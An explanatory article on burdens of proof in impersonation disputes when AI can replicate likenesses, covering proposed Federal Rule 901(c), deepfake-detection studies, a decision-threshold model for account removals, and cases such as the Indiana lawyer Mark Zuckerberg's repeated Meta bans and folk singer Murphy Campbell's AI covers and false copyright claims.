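# Who must prove they are real when AI can copy a person's face, voice and work

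## What a burden of proof is when a likeness no longer proves identity

An impersonation dispute arises when a platform must decide whether an account or content comes from the person it appears to come from. Until recently, a familiar face or voice settled most such questions. Generative AI has weakened that proof because almost anyone can now quickly and cheaply make a digital replica, a realistic computer-generated copy of a real person's face or voice. When a likeness no longer settles the dispute, the outcome depends largely on who must supply other evidence, how convincing it must be, and what happens if nobody has any. The oldest rules on these points, and most of the vocabulary, come from the courts.

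The Iowa Supreme Court faced a dispute of this kind in *State v. Amyda* (Brown, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, 2026). A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the recording device and could not trace the file's history. The defendant objected that no witness to the events could vouch for the video and that it might be a deepfake, an AI fabrication that passes for a real recording. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had tampered with this video. The court held that the video was admissible and affirmed the conviction.

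Nobody in that courtroom could prove where the file came from, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. A burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing enough evidence or lose. Lawyers divide it into two duties. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to put forward something specific, and a party who puts forward nothing loses the point before anyone weighs it. The burden of persuading is the duty to convince whoever decides, so any remaining doubt counts against the party who carries it. The standard of proof is how convinced the decider must be. American civil courts mostly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. The default is the outcome when neither side has proved its claim.

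In Iowa the prosecution had to produce evidence that the video was genuine. The woman's testimony was enough, because the standard for letting a jury see a recording is low. The defendant then needed a specific reason to doubt the video but had only a general worry. In other cases, prosecutors must prove that content is fake. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in that state's first deepfake prosecution, and Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it has become to prove that content is AI-generated.

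In a dispute on a platform, the complainant asks the platform to act, and the respondent is the party whose account or content would be affected. The platform makes a false rejection when it treats a real person as an impostor, and a false acceptance when it treats an impostor as the real person.

### A burden that shifts: proposed Federal Rule 901(c)

In US federal courts, a party who offers a recording (the proponent) needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the proponent says it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, has written a separate two-step procedure for suspected deepfakes in a working draft, Rule 901(c).

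The party who objects to the recording must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it in whole or in part. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough. If the objector fails, the ordinary low standard applies and the recording normally goes before the jury. If the objector succeeds, the burden passes to the party offering the recording, who must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The objector must normally give notice before trial so that the other side has time to answer.

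The committee thinks it would waste everyone's time to make proponents show that each video they offer is not a deepfake. But it thinks a higher standard is fair once there is a particular reason for doubt, since any member of the public can make a deepfake and jurors have trouble spotting one. The change would affect eyewitness testimony most. Today, testimony from someone who recognises a voice or a room is usually enough to get a recording admitted. Under the draft, it would not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because an honest witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing.

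The hard part has been deciding how much the objector must show at the first step. In 2024 the committee rejected a version that made the objector prove the item more likely than not fake. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that the committee thought this too high an initial burden. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, has proposed eight kinds of fact that could meet a lower burden, which Brinsa (2026) lists in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. They include odd or missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing original where the proponent offers a copy, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording itself. The rest concern the file's documentation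 and surrounding circumstances, which favours whoever keeps the records.

That list might have changed the argument in Iowa, although the federal rules do not apply there. The prosecution offered a copy and had no history for the file. A judge working from the draft could have found those facts enough for the first step, and the woman's recognition of the scene might then not have been enough for the second.

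The draft is not currently in force. In May 2026 the committee decided that no amendment was warranted yet because courts had seen so few deepfakes, but it kept the text ready in case that changed. It heard from a panel of technical experts in Boston on October 15 and still had not approved the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Many judges would apply something like the draft's first step anyway. In a 2026 survey, about four in five said they would demand some initial showing, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

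The case for waiting rests on limited data. Of the 931 judges who responded to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment, though nobody has established that AI made it. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and nobody disclosed the fabrication in open court until the informant's own sentencing for obstructing justice.

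### Four claims that people run together

A court asks whether a recording is what the party offering it says it is. Online, "is this real?" can mean several things, and evidence that answers one is often irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This is a human | A liveness check (a test that a living person is in front of the camera), or a personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real and distinct person | Which human it is |
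| This is the person named | Identity proofing: a check that a claimed legal identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it, usually with an official document and a matching face | Whether that person has run the account all along |
| This is whoever has always run the account | Proof of continuity: old login records, the original email address, unpublished drafts, a cryptographic key that the holder published years ago | The holder's legal name, and whether a thief now has the email or the key |
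| The person consented to this recording | A signed licence, a message agreeing to it, the person's own statement | Whether a camera or a computer made it |

Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reports that Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the evidence committee, described an AI video on social media that shows him as a maniacal Nazi who sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican." Even if the person who posted it passed a liveness check, produced a passport and proved ten years' control of the account, none of that would help establish whether Furman agreed to appear in the video.

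Knowing whether a recording is AI-generated doesn't settle any of the four claims. A singer can license a replica of her own voice, and an impostor can build a fake profile entirely from genuine photographs. Identity proofing checks more directly whether a name belongs to the person using it, but it also produces errors, so the US standard for it sets error limits.

### How well people and detectors do

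Evidence law leaves authenticity to judges and juries. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that this arrangement assumes, without saying so, that judges and juries can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Platform moderators who judge a reported video by eye rely on the same assumption. Recent measurements cast doubt on it.

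In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real video clips of a single person speaking in public and made 2,420 synthetic ones with seven recent generators. All the clips were silent and five seconds long. People correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two slightly older collections, so the newer generators account for much of the difficulty.

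Listeners do somewhat better with voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on speech from 138 synthesis systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. They caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice services, which are the easiest for an impostor to obtain. Overall accuracy rose with practice from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then levelled off at about twenty rounds. This suggests a limit to how much training can improve moderators' ability to detect fakes by ear alone.

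People judging still portraits did only slightly better than guessing in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), averaging 54%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which tested people with scam phone calls, they classified only 37.5% of clips correctly. That is worse than guessing, but the test had 22 participants, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Automated detectors range from very good to useless, depending largely on whether they were trained on similar fakes. Müller and Choong's voice detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% of the time on speech from newer systems that work like language models. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published video detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They measured the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is equivalent to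 guessing. The nine scored between 76% and 94% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, and between 44% and 70% on the new clips. The two detectors whose results they broke down by source did much worse on commercial generators than on open ones. Retraining on current fakes might recover some of the lost performance, but only until new generators appear.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an older test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular general-purpose chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves, as Ahmed reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). At the Boston meeting, OpenAI's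 policy counsel Shira Anderson said, by Brinsa's account, that she does not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images will exist in the future. The voice results give some reason to doubt her forecast as a general rule, but a platform drawing up a procedure today cannot count on a detector to settle its disputes.

### The liar's dividend

Good fakes also help people disown real recordings. As the public learns what AI can do, it becomes more plausible to dismiss a genuine, damaging video as a deepfake. This effect is called the liar's dividend. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued that a video of Elon Musk could be a deepfake, but the judge rejected the argument, according to the Purdue Global Law School. In 2025, an Ontario court heard unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The court accepted that the technology exists and is improving but rejected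 the claims, as Lee notes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

Ordinary listeners may have become more likely to doubt real recordings. When Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 study that used the same game, accuracy on fakes had hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech had dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. Listeners now judged real speech to be fake more than a third of the time. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of authentic recordings. However, the players chose to take part, and some of the drop may come from the clips because the 2026 game used newer collections of recordings.

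Courts answer the liar's dividend by requiring a claim of fakery to relate to the specific evidence in dispute. The evidence committee cites a 2019 appeal in which the judges upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. The first step of Rule 901(c) would apply the same idea to deepfakes. A platform could likewise ask anyone who calls a recording fake to point to something about that recording. Such a rule would hurt real victims who know that a video is fake but have no access to the file, the metadata or the account that posted it.

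### When to remove an account

A platform usually has to act before it is certain. How sure should it be? Let W be the cost of removing a real person, M the cost of leaving an impostor in place, and *p* the probability that the account belongs to an impostor. Removal carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × W, and leaving the account up carries one of *p* × M. Removal is the cheaper choice when

*p* > W / (W + M).

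This threshold is a standard of proof expressed as a number. If removing a real person is as bad as leaving an impostor, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. If removing a real person is nine times as bad, it is 90%.

Evidence changes *p* through its likelihood ratio: how often a signal turns up among impostors, divided by how often it turns up among real people. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

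posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

On a hypothetical platform where 70% of reported accounts are impostors, the prior odds that a reported account is an impostor are 7 to 3. A signal that is 20 times as likely to appear on an impostor's account as on a genuine one raises those odds to 140 to 3, a probability of about 98%. The platform should then remove the account unless it considers a wrongful removal more than about 47 times as harmful as a missed impostor.

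Suppose the only signal has a ratio of 1, meaning it is equally common in both groups. The probability stays at 70%, so the default determines the outcome. If W = M, the threshold is 50%, the platform removes every reported account, and 30% of the people it removes are real. With the same accounts and evidence but W = 3M, the threshold is 75%, the platform removes nobody, and every impostor stays.

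Human judgment is much closer to this second signal than to the first. In the *DF26* study, people called 52.6% of fake clips and 24% of real clips fake, which gives a "fake" verdict a ratio of about 2.2. For the voices in Müller and Choong's game, the ratio is about 2. If all impostors post generated video and all real people post genuine video, a reviewer's "fake" verdict raises the 70% probability of an impostor to 84%, and a "real" verdict lowers it to 59%. With W = M, the platform removes the account either way, so the review changes nothing. With W = 3M, the reviewer's verdict decides the case, but about one in six removed accounts belongs to a real person, and nearly half of the impostors keep their accounts. A voice detector that was right 94.5% of the time on both real and fake speech would have a ratio of about 17, so a detector that kept its accuracy outside the laboratory would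 be a large improvement.

The prior matters as much as the signal. If a platform scanned all its accounts and 5% were impostors, the same signal, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise the probability that a flagged account is an impostor to only 51%. Complaints therefore help by raising the prior, but only while most of them are honest. Removing accounts by default invites false complaints, and each one lowers the 70%.

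Silence can be evidence too. Suppose a platform asks respondents for an official document, and 90% of impostors fail to send one, compared with 30% of real people. Failure is then three times as likely from an impostor, and this ratio of 3 raises the probability that a respondent is an impostor from 70% to 87.5%. If most real people also lack the document, or have good reason not to show it, the ratio falls towards 1 and their silence is very weak evidence. A platform that still treats silence as an admission will remove these real people along with the impostors.

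A reversible freeze eases the problem by lowering W. If the platform hides an account for three days and then restores its posts, followers and earnings in full, a real person loses far less than from a permanent removal. If W drops from 3M to half of M, the threshold falls from 75% to 33%, and the platform can act on the 70% it started with while it looks for better evidence. This works only if the freeze is short and the restoration complete, because a musician whose account disappears in the week of a release may never recover the loss.

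The person wrongly removed bears W, while the person copied and anyone the copy deceives bear M. The platform sets the threshold but may bear little of either, so its choice can reflect the cost of a review more than the harm of a mistake. The answers to four questions are enough to show how a platform has weighed W against M in practice: who had to prove what, which evidence counted, what happened by default, and who bore the harm of a mistake.

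## A lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg, removed by Facebook for impersonation

Mark S. Zuckerberg has practised bankruptcy law in Indianapolis for more than 38 years. Facebook keeps removing his accounts for impersonating its founder, who has the same name. His case involves no digital replica, but it is a useful starting point because he had almost every document a platform could ask for and still kept losing his accounts.

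Around 2009 Facebook refused to let the lawyer open an account. He sent copies of his driver's licence, birth certificate and bar association licence "just to get them to believe that I exist," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook reportedly disables account of attorney Mark S. Zuckerberg* (2011). Facebook accepted the documents, but in 2011 it removed his personal account on the ground that he was lying about his name. A spokeswoman said that reviewers look at thousands of reported items a day and "make an occasional mistake." Facebook restored the account and apologised by email.

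In September 2025 he sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Marion Superior Court in Indiana. *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the company had by then disabled his business account five times and his personal one four times in eight years. Other reports of the same complaint give different figures. Dexerto's *Mark Zuckerberg files lawsuit against Meta after Facebook account gets repeatedly disabled* lists five removals of the personal account and at least four of the business page, while Lacsina's *Meta's Mark E. Zuckerberg sued by US lawyer Mark S. Zuckerberg* lists nine of the personal account and five of the business page. Rogelberg's figures are the most likely because they match the local television report reprinted in Practice Source's *Lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg sues Meta* (2025), and The Indiana Lawyer also gives a total of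 nine.

The complaint alleges that Meta accused him each time of "impersonating a celebrity" and of breaking its "authentic name" rule, which had already affected drag performers and Native American users. Each time, Meta made him scan his driver's licence and a credit card and submit videos of his face. Reinstatement sometimes took four to six months, and the account stayed down while he waited. Meta therefore removed the account on its own suspicion, and he had to prove his identity to get it back.

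The lawyer also bore most of the financial loss from the mistake. He had spent about $11,000 advertising his practice on Facebook, and Meta kept the money even though it kept removing the pages he was advertising. He compared it to renting a billboard and having the owner throw a blanket over it. He thinks he also lost clients to competitors during the months he was offline, but that loss is harder to document.

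NewsNation's *Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg to sue Facebook* lists the suit's five counts. Two allege that Meta broke its contract with him and the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. A third, promissory estoppel, applies when someone reasonably relies on a promise and loses by it, even without a full contract. The fourth is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The last asks for an injunction, a court order to stop Meta from disabling his accounts again. He also wants his advertising money and legal fees. The injunction is the unusual part because it would settle future disputes about his name in advance, which nine rounds of documents had failed to do.

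Meta admitted almost at once that the lawyer's account had most recently been "disabled in error." In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg, the Lawyer, Is Suing Mark Zuckerberg, the CEO*, a spokesperson said the company had reinstated the account and was "working to try and prevent this from happening in the future." The lawyer did not drop his suit after the apology, according to Now I Know's *Why is Mark Zuckerberg Suing Facebook?*. The press has reported no ruling, dismissal or settlement since.

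### Why proof accepted once did not count the next time

Meta admitted the error in its statement but didn't explain it. The pattern of removals suggests that Facebook used his documents to settle one dispute but kept no lasting record that would prevent the next.

There is good reason to be suspicious of the name, because scammers use it. When one scheme promised people money from Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, callers hoping to collect swamped the lawyer's Indianapolis office. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 accounts flagged for using this name belong to impostors, so the prior odds that a flagged account is fake are 99 to 1. Now suppose the account's owner passes a check of licence and face, and that a real Mark Zuckerberg is 1,000 times as likely to pass as an impostor. The odds that the account is fake fall to 99 to 1,000, a probability of about 9%. Facebook should then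 leave the account alone unless it thinks a missed impostor is more than about ten times as harmful as a wrongful removal.

A year later the same filter flags the same account for the same name. The second flag adds no evidence, because the calculation already included the name and the account would have that name whether or not the check was right. The probability should stay at 9%. A system that has discarded the earlier result, or never consults it, starts again from 99% and removes him.

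Facebook would have reason to check a verified account again if a thief took it over, if its owner sold it, or if the lawyer himself posted the founder's photograph and asked strangers for money. But each accusation against him was about his name, which his documents had already proved.

Facebook had marked his account as verified, The Indiana Lawyer reports, but the removals continued. Perhaps the mark was visible to users but had no effect on the system that looks for impostors. Or it may have covered his personal account and not the firm's page, which would help explain why the page was removed, but not why the account was. Either way, repeating the check took Meta very little effort, since he was the one who had to provide documents and wait.

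A newer lawsuit suggests that one part of Meta still has trouble acting on what another part knows. Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, let Meta's own AI agent, Muse, run parts of his business for several months. When he gave it access to his company's Facebook pages, Meta's moderation disabled them on suspicion that the agent was a hacker, according to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media. Thomas sued in November 2026, claiming at least $25,000 in lost work and seeking $75,000. His passport would not have helped much, because Meta apparently doubted whether he was still running the pages. He needed to show that he had authorised the agent, which was a Meta product. No court has yet tested his allegations.

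### When the impostor files the report

Facebook seems to have suspected the lawyer of impersonation because of his name. On Instagram, which Meta also owns, some people deliberately raise that suspicion about other users and charge to get their accounts removed.

Vice's technology site, Motherboard, investigated this trade in 2021. One seller on an underground forum charged $60 to get an account banned and claimed to have earned more than $10,000 in under a month. Another charged between €5 and €30, depending on the number of followers. The first seller would take a verified Instagram account, make it look like the target's, and report the target's account as the copy. The seller said a single report was enough.

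The trick worked because the badge stayed with the account after somebody changed the name and photograph. Instagram had verified a different identity, but people still trusted the badge. The Indianapolis lawyer had the opposite problem. The name on his verified account had not changed, yet the badge convinced nobody. To work in both cases, a record of verification would have to be tied to the details it verified. It would lapse when the name or photograph changed, and it would count in the owner's favor as long as they stayed the same.

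Sellers also exploited rules other than the one against impersonation. Vice spoke to a man known on Instagram as flanvel, whose account disappeared after someone falsely reported it for self-harm. Instagram restored it for a few hours and then took it down again. Victims often received an offer of help right after the ban. One message quoted $3,500 to $4,000 to restore an account, with a deposit of $1,500. Flanvel noticed that the accounts behind his ban and the one offering to reverse it followed each other.

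In 2023, ProPublica investigated the most notorious of these sellers, who went by OBN. OBN claimed to have made about $300,000 from banning and unbanning accounts, and described the same impersonation method. OBN also hacked into accounts to post offensive material, and advertised software for filing false reports. More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers combined, told ProPublica that they had lost accounts shortly after OBN threatened to report them. They could not always tell which method OBN had used, so their losses cannot all be attributed to false impersonation reports.

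Those losses were large. The music manager Kristian Murphy had been earning $15,000 to $20,000 a month from an account that Meta disabled within hours of a threat. Even at the lower figure, the account earned the $60 price of a ban about every three hours. Danii Banks, a model with nearly 8 million followers, put her lost income at $300,000. Kay Jenkins, a Miami estate agent and model, paid more than $10,000 to get her account back, most of it to OBN, who was posing as a Meta employee. OBN had copied a real employee's name, photograph and biography on the messaging app Telegram. The impersonation was easy because Jenkins was looking for a person at Meta and had no other way to reach one.

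Meta accepted that OBN had some short-term success in abusing its reporting systems. It said it had dealt with those cases and removed dozens of linked accounts, and that OBN more often cheated people by falsely claiming it could ban or restore accounts. That last claim is plausible because a seller has an incentive to exaggerate, but it would not explain why some victims' accounts vanished soon after a threat.

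One of them, the former adult performer Tiara Johnson, sued Meta for breach of contract after losing an account with 2.8 million followers. Her evidence included a conversation in which OBN said that someone had paid $3,000 for the ban. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no obligation to provide her with an account. If a court accepts that argument, a wrongly removed user may have no claim even with proof that the report was false. The argument is harder to use against the Indianapolis lawyer, because he paid Meta for advertising.

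After ProPublica found in 2022 that people were paying $25,000 or more for fraudulently obtained badges, Meta took badges away from hundreds of accounts, which removed some of the sellers' tools. By early 2023 it had added a recovery tool for hacked users and was letting more people complain to a human agent. In December 2025 it opened a single support hub for Facebook and Instagram. Meta claims its new support system has helped cut account hacks by more than 30% worldwide, according to iPhone in Canada's *Meta Launches Unified Support Hub for Facebook, Instagram* (2025).

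In 2026 Meta also said that its newer AI systems reduce impersonation of high-profile accounts by over 80%, Vanguard reports. That would substantially help celebrities and the people cheated by their impersonators. But the figure measures only false acceptances, where an impersonator passes as real. A system could achieve the same reduction while removing every other person called Mark Zuckerberg, so the figure needs a matching one for false rejections, such as the lawyer's nine removals.

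### Appealing to Meta in 2026

The owner of a disabled account gets a notification and can then ask for a review. Meta's AI support assistant explains why the company removed content, shows the options for appeal, and takes reports of impersonation. It answers in under five seconds. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes a more gradual rollout for people who can't log in, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

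Owners then try to prove who they are, usually with an identity document. Meta has also introduced a selfie video as an option for account recovery. Neither proves that the same person has controlled the account throughout. If the accusation is fraud, identity may be irrelevant, because a real person with a genuine passport can still defraud people.

Users can also pay for help. In February 2023 Meta's founder announced a subscription that combines account verification with "access to a real person for common account issues." For a company with a large following, the price may be trivial compared with losing a week of business. But when the error is Meta's, it is odd that the user pays to have someone look at it. Those who don't subscribe depend more on the assistant and the ordinary queue.

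Sources disagree about whether a human decides ordinary appeals. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take on more of its enforcement. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states that expert teams handle high-impact decisions, "like making the final decision on appeals of account disablement." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes a system in which AI judges both the accounts and the appeals. It adds that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. Both descriptions could be true if software rejects most appeals and people see only those that reach a last stage, or if a person approves the software's recommendation after a few seconds. A user whose appeal is rejected cannot tell which happened.

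Users who appeal may learn little about the decision, as Camille Hanson's case shows. She and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, saying they had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

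Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Her documents were good evidence of who she was, but she needed someone to consider who had been using the accounts when the material appeared. Creators interviewed about losing their accounts describe similar failed attempts to recover them.

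These cases show that serious mistakes happen and can survive an appeal, but not how often. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, but that isn't a count of wrongful bans. Some signers may have lost their accounts for good reason, and some people who lost accounts wrongly will never have heard of the petition.

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said in reply that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Those five cases are therefore poor evidence about the new system. The 13% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many mistakes staff make. If they would have made 100,000 on a given set of accounts, the new tools would make 87,000. The figure also depends on how Meta identifies mistakes.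 If it relies mainly on successful appeals, an appeals process that wrongly rejects people will make the tools look more accurate than they are.

Simply making accounts easier to recover would also make them easier to steal. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A thief may have a more convincing story than the locked-out owner, but proof of continuity would help Meta tell them apart. Meta already has some of that proof in its older login records, so it could check those before asking the owner for anything.

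### What the Digital Services Act adds in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users in the EU rights that the Indianapolis lawyer does not have. It applies when a platform suspends or closes an account as well as when it removes a post. It protects users like the Hansons, who run their business from Portugal.

Article 17 requires the platform to give clear and specific reasons. The platform has to set out the facts it relied on, name the law or the rule in its terms and conditions that it thinks the user broke, and disclose whether it used automated means. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether it acted on somebody's notice or on its own initiative. This puts what evidence law calls a burden of production on the platform. A user who learns that the only evidence against him is his name can respond with a birth certificate.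 A user who learns that someone reported him can suggest that the report was malicious, although the platform does not normally have to identify who sent it.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. But "supervise" is a loose term, and a person who approves hundreds of recommended rejections an hour might technically meet the requirement. The platform must reverse its original decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds for thinking it was wrong, so the burden of persuasion remains largely on the user, as it does in Meta's own process.

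The larger change is Article 21, which lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The body should normally decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or within 180 days if the dispute is very complex. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless he clearly acted in bad faith. The company therefore bears part of the cost of a false rejection, which gives it some reason to keep a record of a birth certificate it has already checked.

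Meta must engage with the process in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding. If Meta declines to follow it, the user would have to go to court. The account can also stay down in the meantime. Ninety days is shorter than the lawyer's six-month wait but still far too long for a business that finds its customers on Instagram. Meta told the Hansons that "all your information will be permanently deleted." The delay could be worse for someone in their position, because an account restored without its posts and followers is close to a new account.

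Ban-for-hire sellers are harder for the Act to stop. Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices, and then to suspend the handling of their notices. That should catch a script that repeatedly reports the same account, but the seller in the Vice investigation needed only one report for each target and could spread the reports over several accounts. A convincing duplicate profile also makes a false report look well founded, at least to a reviewer who does not check when the duplicate took on its name and photograph. Because the article is written for notices of illegal content, a report that relies only on Instagram's own impersonation rule may fall outside it.

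## Murphy Campbell, a singer who lost revenue to a false claim on her own recordings

Murphy Campbell is a folk singer from North Carolina who performs traditional Appalachian songs. She kept her accounts but lost advertising revenue because a stranger registered a claim to her recordings before she had registered them herself.

In January 2026, Murphy Campbell found songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the vocals sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had taken her performances from YouTube, made AI covers of them and released the covers under her name. O’Brien (2026), in *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors, and both rated it probably AI-generated. Campbell's own statement that she never released the track is better evidence. She had to complain repeatedly ("I became a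 pest") before the fakes came down. Even then, at least one stayed on Spotify under a second profile also called Murphy Campbell.

On March 25, the day Rolling Stone published an article about the fakes, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded a series of videos to YouTube through Vydia, a music distributor. The videos never became public, but the uploader used them to claim several of Campbell's videos through Content ID, YouTube's automated copyright system. YouTube then told Campbell that she was "now sharing revenues with the copyright owners" of the music in her video of "Darling Corey", according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). But Campbell said in a video quoted by Rude Vulture, "I am no longer making money on YouTube." By April 4 Vydia had released the claims and banned the user.

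Campbell's video presented the two incidents roughly as one story, in which a thief cloned her voice and then used the clone to claim her work. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, says that the incidents were separate, that Vydia has no connection to Timeless IR, the name behind the Spotify covers, and that nobody used AI to make the copyright claims. The timing is suspicious, but an unrelated opportunist could have found Campbell through the Rolling Stone article and acted within hours.

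### How a track reaches the wrong profile

Spotify receives music from what it calls content providers, which can be labels, distributors or delivery platforms. An independent musician gives a distributor an audio file, a title and the artist's name. The distributor sends these to Spotify, which lists the release on the profile of the artist it believes the name refers to. Nobody asks that artist whether the recording is hers unless she has turned on a review step.

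DistroKid, a large distributor, warns that a release can land on the wrong artist's page by accident when several artists use the same name. An impostor can put one there deliberately, since entering someone else's name requires no more proof than entering one's own.

Impostors have also chosen artists who are unlikely to notice. 404 Media's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission* describes a new song on the official page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who was murdered in 1989. An AI song also appeared on the profile of Here We Go Magic, a band that had released nothing for years. "Who's to say we're even checking or paying attention," band member Temple told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Spotify agreed to remove that song after NPR asked about it.

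In each of these cases the uploader did not have to prove anything, while the artist, or whoever managed a dead artist's work, had to notice the fake and complain. In the meantime the artist bore the harm, which can include confused fans, distorted listening statistics and lost payments.

### Why the first to register wins

A company with access to YouTube's Content ID uploads a recording as a reference file and declares which rights it owns and in which countries. It also chooses whether YouTube should block other people's videos that contain the same music, track their audience, or redirect their advertising revenue to the company. YouTube turns the recording into an acoustic fingerprint, a compact description of the sound, and compares it with users' uploads. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system looks first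 for the same recording and, if it finds none, for the same melody. After a match, it automatically applies the company's choice. Claimants take the revenue in more than 90% of cases.

A match between recordings shows that two files contain the same performance, but not whose performance it is. The fingerprints would match equally well whether Murphy Rider had copied Campbell or Campbell had copied Murphy Rider, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of who copied whom. The outcome therefore depends on Content ID's default, which favours whoever supplied the reference file because the database contains that party's declaration of ownership and nothing from the other side.

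Campbell had supplied nothing. LaManna thinks someone noticed that her recordings were missing from the databases distributors use to recognise music, and "exploited the system to file the song first." On April 3 he pointed out that the recordings were still missing.

Campbell could not easily have registered her recordings with Content ID on her own. YouTube reserves direct access for owners of large catalogues that users often copy, and only 7,626 companies and other bodies have it, according to YouTube's Transparency Report for 2025. Independent musicians usually go through a distributor or a rights-management firm, which takes a fee or a share of the revenue. Murphy Rider got access the same way. The restriction is meant to prevent abuse, but it depends on each distributor knowing its customers.

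YouTube had evidence that could have distinguished Campbell from the claimant. Her videos were already on the site when the reference files arrived. An earlier upload doesn't prove ownership, since a fan can post a label's song years before the label registers it. But these were a folk singer's own performances on her own channel, and the claim rested on files that had never been public. That seems reason enough for a person to review the claim before YouTube redirects any revenue.

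LaManna argued that AI played no part in the claims, writing that a reference file needs an exact match and that "an AI interpolation won't create a claim." That fits the search for the same recording, but the melody search can match a new performance of the same tune. An AI cover could lead to a claim if its uploader also declared ownership of the composition. LaManna's account is still more likely, because copying the sound from Campbell's videos would have been easier than cloning her voice and would have produced a better match. The reference videos could settle the question, but they have not been published, and YouTube declined to comment to O'Brien.

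### Who owns a recording of an old song

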